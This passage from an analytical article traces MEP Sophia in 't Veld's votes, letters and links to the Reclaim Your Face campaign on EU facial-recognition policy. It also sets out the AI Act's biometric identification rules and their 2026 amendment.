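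The AI Act, as adopted, kept exceptions of this kind. Rosamunde Van Brakel, writing in the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, accepts that the cameras will not identify people all the time, but warns that once a country has passed the necessary law, it can install them widely. In July 2026 the EU warned Italy that monitoring citizens with AI would breach the Act (Magenta, 2026, *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*). By 1 October Italy had turned on real-time identification (McConvey, 2026, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*).

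## Her votes, joint letters and links to the Reclaim Your Face campaign

In 't Veld voted in May 2023 for a version of the AI Act that would have banned live face recognition in public places. Ten months later she voted for the final law, which lets police use it in some cases. She has no known formal tie to Reclaim Your Face, the main European campaign for a ban, and she did not sign the toughest of the letters that MEPs sent in its support.

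### The campaign and its supporters

Reclaim Your Face is a coalition of about eighty civil society groups that want the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, runs it. Its members include Privacy International, Bits of Freedom and the Chaos Computer Club, which all oppose Clearview AI. The partners listed in Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021) also include Amnesty International and a federation of football supporters.

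The campaign's main formal tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, a kind of petition to the Commission that doesn't oblige it to propose a law. Organisers need a million signatures from at least seven member states within a year, and the Commission must then respond within six months, according to Biometric Update's *EU citizens initiative calls for ban on biometric mass surveillance systems*.

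The initiative fell far short of the signatures it needed. Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard* reports almost 50,000 in April 2021 and over 61,000 that October, and Statewatch's *EU* reports over 70,000 by May 2022. In 2023 the campaign's *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance* claimed the support of close to 100,000 citizens and residents. That is probably more than the number of valid signatures, since only EU citizens can sign, and it is still a tenth of what the organisers needed.

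The campaign did much better inside Parliament. In April 2021 its website named four MEPs as supporters: Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja of the Greens/EFA, and Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Kateřina Konečná of The Left. None was a liberal. In 't Veld's absence from the list means very little, because about 700 other members were missing too. She could also have signed the citizens' initiative privately, since nobody publishes the signatories' names.

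There is no better evidence elsewhere of a tie between in 't Veld and the campaign. Reclaim Your Face reported that, while Parliament was working on the AI Act, groups from Italy, Germany, France and Belgium met important MEPs, and one of the two lead members promised to propose a more complete ban. In 't Veld was not a lead member on the Act, and she is not known to have joined EDRi or Bits of Freedom at an event about face recognition. CDT Europe, whose advisory council she now chairs, was not listed among the campaign's members and partners in 2021.

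### Three letters to the Commission

MEPs sent the Commission three letters in the weeks before it proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

The largest joint letter had 116 signatories. eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* dates it to 8 March. The five leaders named in EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021) all came from the Socialists, the Greens and The Left. They wanted the proposal to include "the possibility to ban or prohibit applications of AI" that were incompatible with fundamental rights. An MEP could sign this modest request without having decided that face recognition was one of those applications.

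The letter of 15 April was much more specific. In it, 40 members objected to a leaked draft of the Commission's proposal. The draft banned indiscriminate surveillance but exempted public authorities acting to protect public security. The members argued that governments use public security to justify mass surveillance, so the exemption would defeat the ban. They also feared that the draft's section on biometric identification would give police a legal basis for practices that were then unlawful. They asked for "a clear ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces".

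In 't Veld did not sign. Seven Renew Europe members did, including Jan-Christoph Oetjen and Moritz Körner, who had co-signed the Clearview letters. Three Dutch members from other groups, Tineke Strik, Kim van Sparrentak and Paul Tang, also signed.

In 't Veld may not have signed the letter because she disagreed with its demand, because she thought the group's coordinator shouldn't take a position before the group did, or because she never saw it. Most Renew members didn't sign either. Her missing signature is some evidence that she wasn't among the most active supporters of a ban in spring 2021, but not that she opposed one.

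A day later, 35 members sent another letter, mainly about AI that could worsen discrimination against minorities. Reclaim Your Face counted 61 different people across the two April letters, so 14 must have signed both and 21 only the later one. If In 't Veld signed the later letter, she was one of those 21, but she is not known to have signed it or the one in March.

### The resolution of October 2021

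On 6 October 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in policing by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. It was not binding. LIBE had prepared the text, under the Bulgarian Socialist Petar Vitanov. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) gives the headline demand, but the details were more mixed. According to a summary on Parltrack, Parliament called for:

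- a permanent ban on automated recognition in public places of other features, such as gait, fingerprints and voice;
- a ban on the use of private face recognition databases, with Clearview as the example;
- a moratorium on police face recognition for identification, except to identify victims of crime, until the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights;
- action by the Commission, including infringement proceedings if necessary, against police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places.

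In January 2020, in 't Veld had welcomed a pause on face recognition and complained about Clearview in particular. Parliament was now asking for a pause on police identification and a ban on using databases like Clearview's, which is closer to her position than the headline suggests.

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) led the opposition. Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reports that, the day before the final result, MEPs rejected amendments by some EPP members that would have removed the call for a ban. *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021) places Renew Europe on the other side, with the Socialists and the Greens. Renew Europe's position doesn't establish how in 't Veld herself voted. If she followed it, her vote would be consistent with her earlier statements.

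### Her vote for a ban in May 2023

Renew Europe did not support a ban until September 2022. Earlier that year Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the group and one of Parliament's two lead members on the AI Act, had opposed a ban because he saw a legitimate role for face recognition in police work, according to Biometric Update.

On 11 May 2023, LIBE and the internal market committee voted jointly on their version of the Act. In 't Veld and 82 others voted in favour, 7 voted against and 12 abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023). The committees wanted to ban real-time remote biometric identification in public places without exceptions. Parliament as a whole kept that ban in June. Its position also prohibited retrospective identification, except when police were prosecuting serious crimes and had a court's permission, according to Pingen's *EP's Amendments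 to the AI Act* (2023).

This is the strongest evidence that in 't Veld was willing to support a ban, and it goes further than any of her known statements.

The vote was still on an entire law, to which the committees had proposed more than 700 amendments, so it can reveal little about a member's position on one subject. Among the campaign's supporters, Breyer and Kolaja voted for the text and Konečná and Pelletier voted against it, although all four publicly backed a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

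The clearest test came when the full Parliament voted on 14 June. The EPP wanted to let member states allow real-time identification, with prior authorisation, where strictly necessary for one of three purposes: finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack, or identifying people who had committed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Members voted on missing people separately, so they could support that exception and reject the other two.

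That exception failed by 268 votes to 300, with 48 abstentions, and the other two then lapsed. The figures are in the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 14 czerwca 2023 r* (2024), the Polish edition of the day's minutes. The committees' ban on real-time identification passed by 335 to 235, with 49 abstentions, and the complete position by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The larger majority for the complete position shows that many members who disliked the ban accepted it as a starting point for negotiations with the governments.

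In 't Veld was in the chamber that day and voted on an agreement with Thailand shortly beforehand. Her committee vote makes it likely that she opposed the EPP's exceptions, but doesn't prove it.

### What became law

Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a final text in December 2023, without the complete ban on real-time identification that Parliament had sought. Parliament's press release, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), listed "bans" on social scoring but only "limits" on police use of biometric identification.

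| Practice | Parliament's position, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time identification by police in public places | Banned | Banned, with exceptions for three purposes |
| Retrospective identification | Banned, except for prosecuting serious crimes with a court's permission | Allowed as a high-risk use, under conditions |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Banned | Banned |

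Under Article 5 of the Act, police may identify people in real time only where this is strictly necessary to:

- find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locate or identify suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

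A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. The police must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they can start first and request permission within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the particular person they are looking for.

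These exceptions closely resemble the ones Parliament rejected in June, but the threshold for serious crimes is now four years instead of three, and the crime must also be on a list.

The rules for retrospective identification are lighter. Police who search stored footage for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court or an administrative authority for permission, beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need permission for the initial identification of a possible suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime. For example, a detective could compare a robber's face on a shop's camera with police mugshots without permission, so long as other laws allow it. But the Act forbids police to use retrospective identification in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

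The scraping ban is the part of the Act closest to in 't Veld's work on Clearview. It prohibits AI systems that create or expand face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. In 2021 Parliament had also wanted to ban the use of such private databases. Police who only search an existing database aren't clearly creating or expanding it, so the Law Enforcement Directive may remain the stronger obstacle to such searches.

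Campaigners object to the exceptions in principle. On the day of Parliament's June vote, Amnesty International (2023) said that "there is no human rights compliant way to use remote biometric identification", and that no fix, technical or otherwise, could change this. It also wanted the EU to ban the technology's development, sale and export. The governments reply with essentially the same case as von der Leyen, for narrow, supervised searches.

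A judge's permission does not protect the bystanders whose faces the software scans. The Act's conditions do more to prevent misuse of the results, but they depend on judges being willing to refuse the police. Under the 24-hour rule, some searches will also be over before a judge sees the request.

### Her vote for the final Act

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In 't Veld voted for it, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024). All four MEPs whom Reclaim Your Face had named as supporters voted against it. Körner and Oetjen abstained.

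She was not the only opponent of face recognition to accept the exceptions. All three Dutch signatories of the letter of 15 April 2021 also voted for the Act. Of the six Renew signatories who took part in the vote, four abstained and two voted in favour. Many people who wanted a complete ban evidently thought a partial one, in a law that also did much else, was better than nothing.

Voting in favour was also the usual choice for someone in her position. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that 80 of the 89 Renew members who voted were in favour, as were 22 of the 26 Dutch members. Renew Europe wrote in *AI Act Parliament approves landmark deal for world's first horizontal AI laws* (2024) that it had "worked relentlessly" to make the Act protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law.

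Loyalty to the group does not fully explain her vote, though. Earlier in the same voting session, in 't Veld was one of 56 members who voted to reopen the agreed text of the European Media Freedom Act to amendments, while 535 voted against. Nine of the 56 came from Renew. She was therefore prepared to challenge a negotiated deal that day, and she could have abstained on the AI Act, as Körner did. She most likely thought the AI Act was worth having as a whole, but her vote does not show what she thought of its biometric rules, and she is not known to have explained it.

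Her vote fits her earlier argument for oversight better than her argument about innocent citizens. The Act requires national legislation and, except in urgent cases, independent permission before police can use live identification, but it still lets them scan a whole crowd for one suspect. The Act's scraping ban fits both arguments.

### Amendments, Europol and Prüm II

In 't Veld is not known to have tabled any amendment on biometric surveillance, and she proposed no resolutions on it. Parltrack's *39 Institutional motions of Sophia in 't Veld* covers 2019 to 2024, and none of the motions' titles mentions face recognition or biometrics. Most of the motions concern the rule of law in countries such as Hungary, Poland and Malta, or the rights of women and LGBTIQ people. Two concern the Pegasus inquiry and the Commission's failure to act on it. This record may not cover everything she worked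 on, because a coordinator can influence a text in negotiations without signing anything.

Two laws on police data would be a different test of her views. One expanded Europol's powers to process data. The other, known as Prüm II, lets police forces in different member states search each other's stored facial images, a form of retrospective identification.

In *MEPs poised to vote blank cheque for Europol using AI tools* (2021), published three weeks after the October resolution, EDRi praised the majority against biometric surveillance but complained of "an astounding silence" from most of LIBE on Europol's use of AI. This criticism doesn't show how in 't Veld voted on either law.

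A vote for the Europol law would not necessarily contradict her position. She had wanted Europol to become a full police force, provided that it was under democratic control, so the vote would be consistent if she considered the new controls adequate. A vote for Prüm II would also be compatible with her criticism of Clearview, because its searches run on official police databases. It would be much harder to reconcile with opposition to all police face recognition.

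### The rules after July 2026

The AI Act's bans on real-time identification and untargeted scraping have applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept both bans.

The amendment did delay the rules for retrospective identification, which are part of the Act's duties for high-risk systems and were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for remote biometric identification and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

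Until December 2027, police who search stored footage for a face do not need the permission that the AI Act will require. They must still meet the Law Enforcement Directive's strict necessity test and follow national law.
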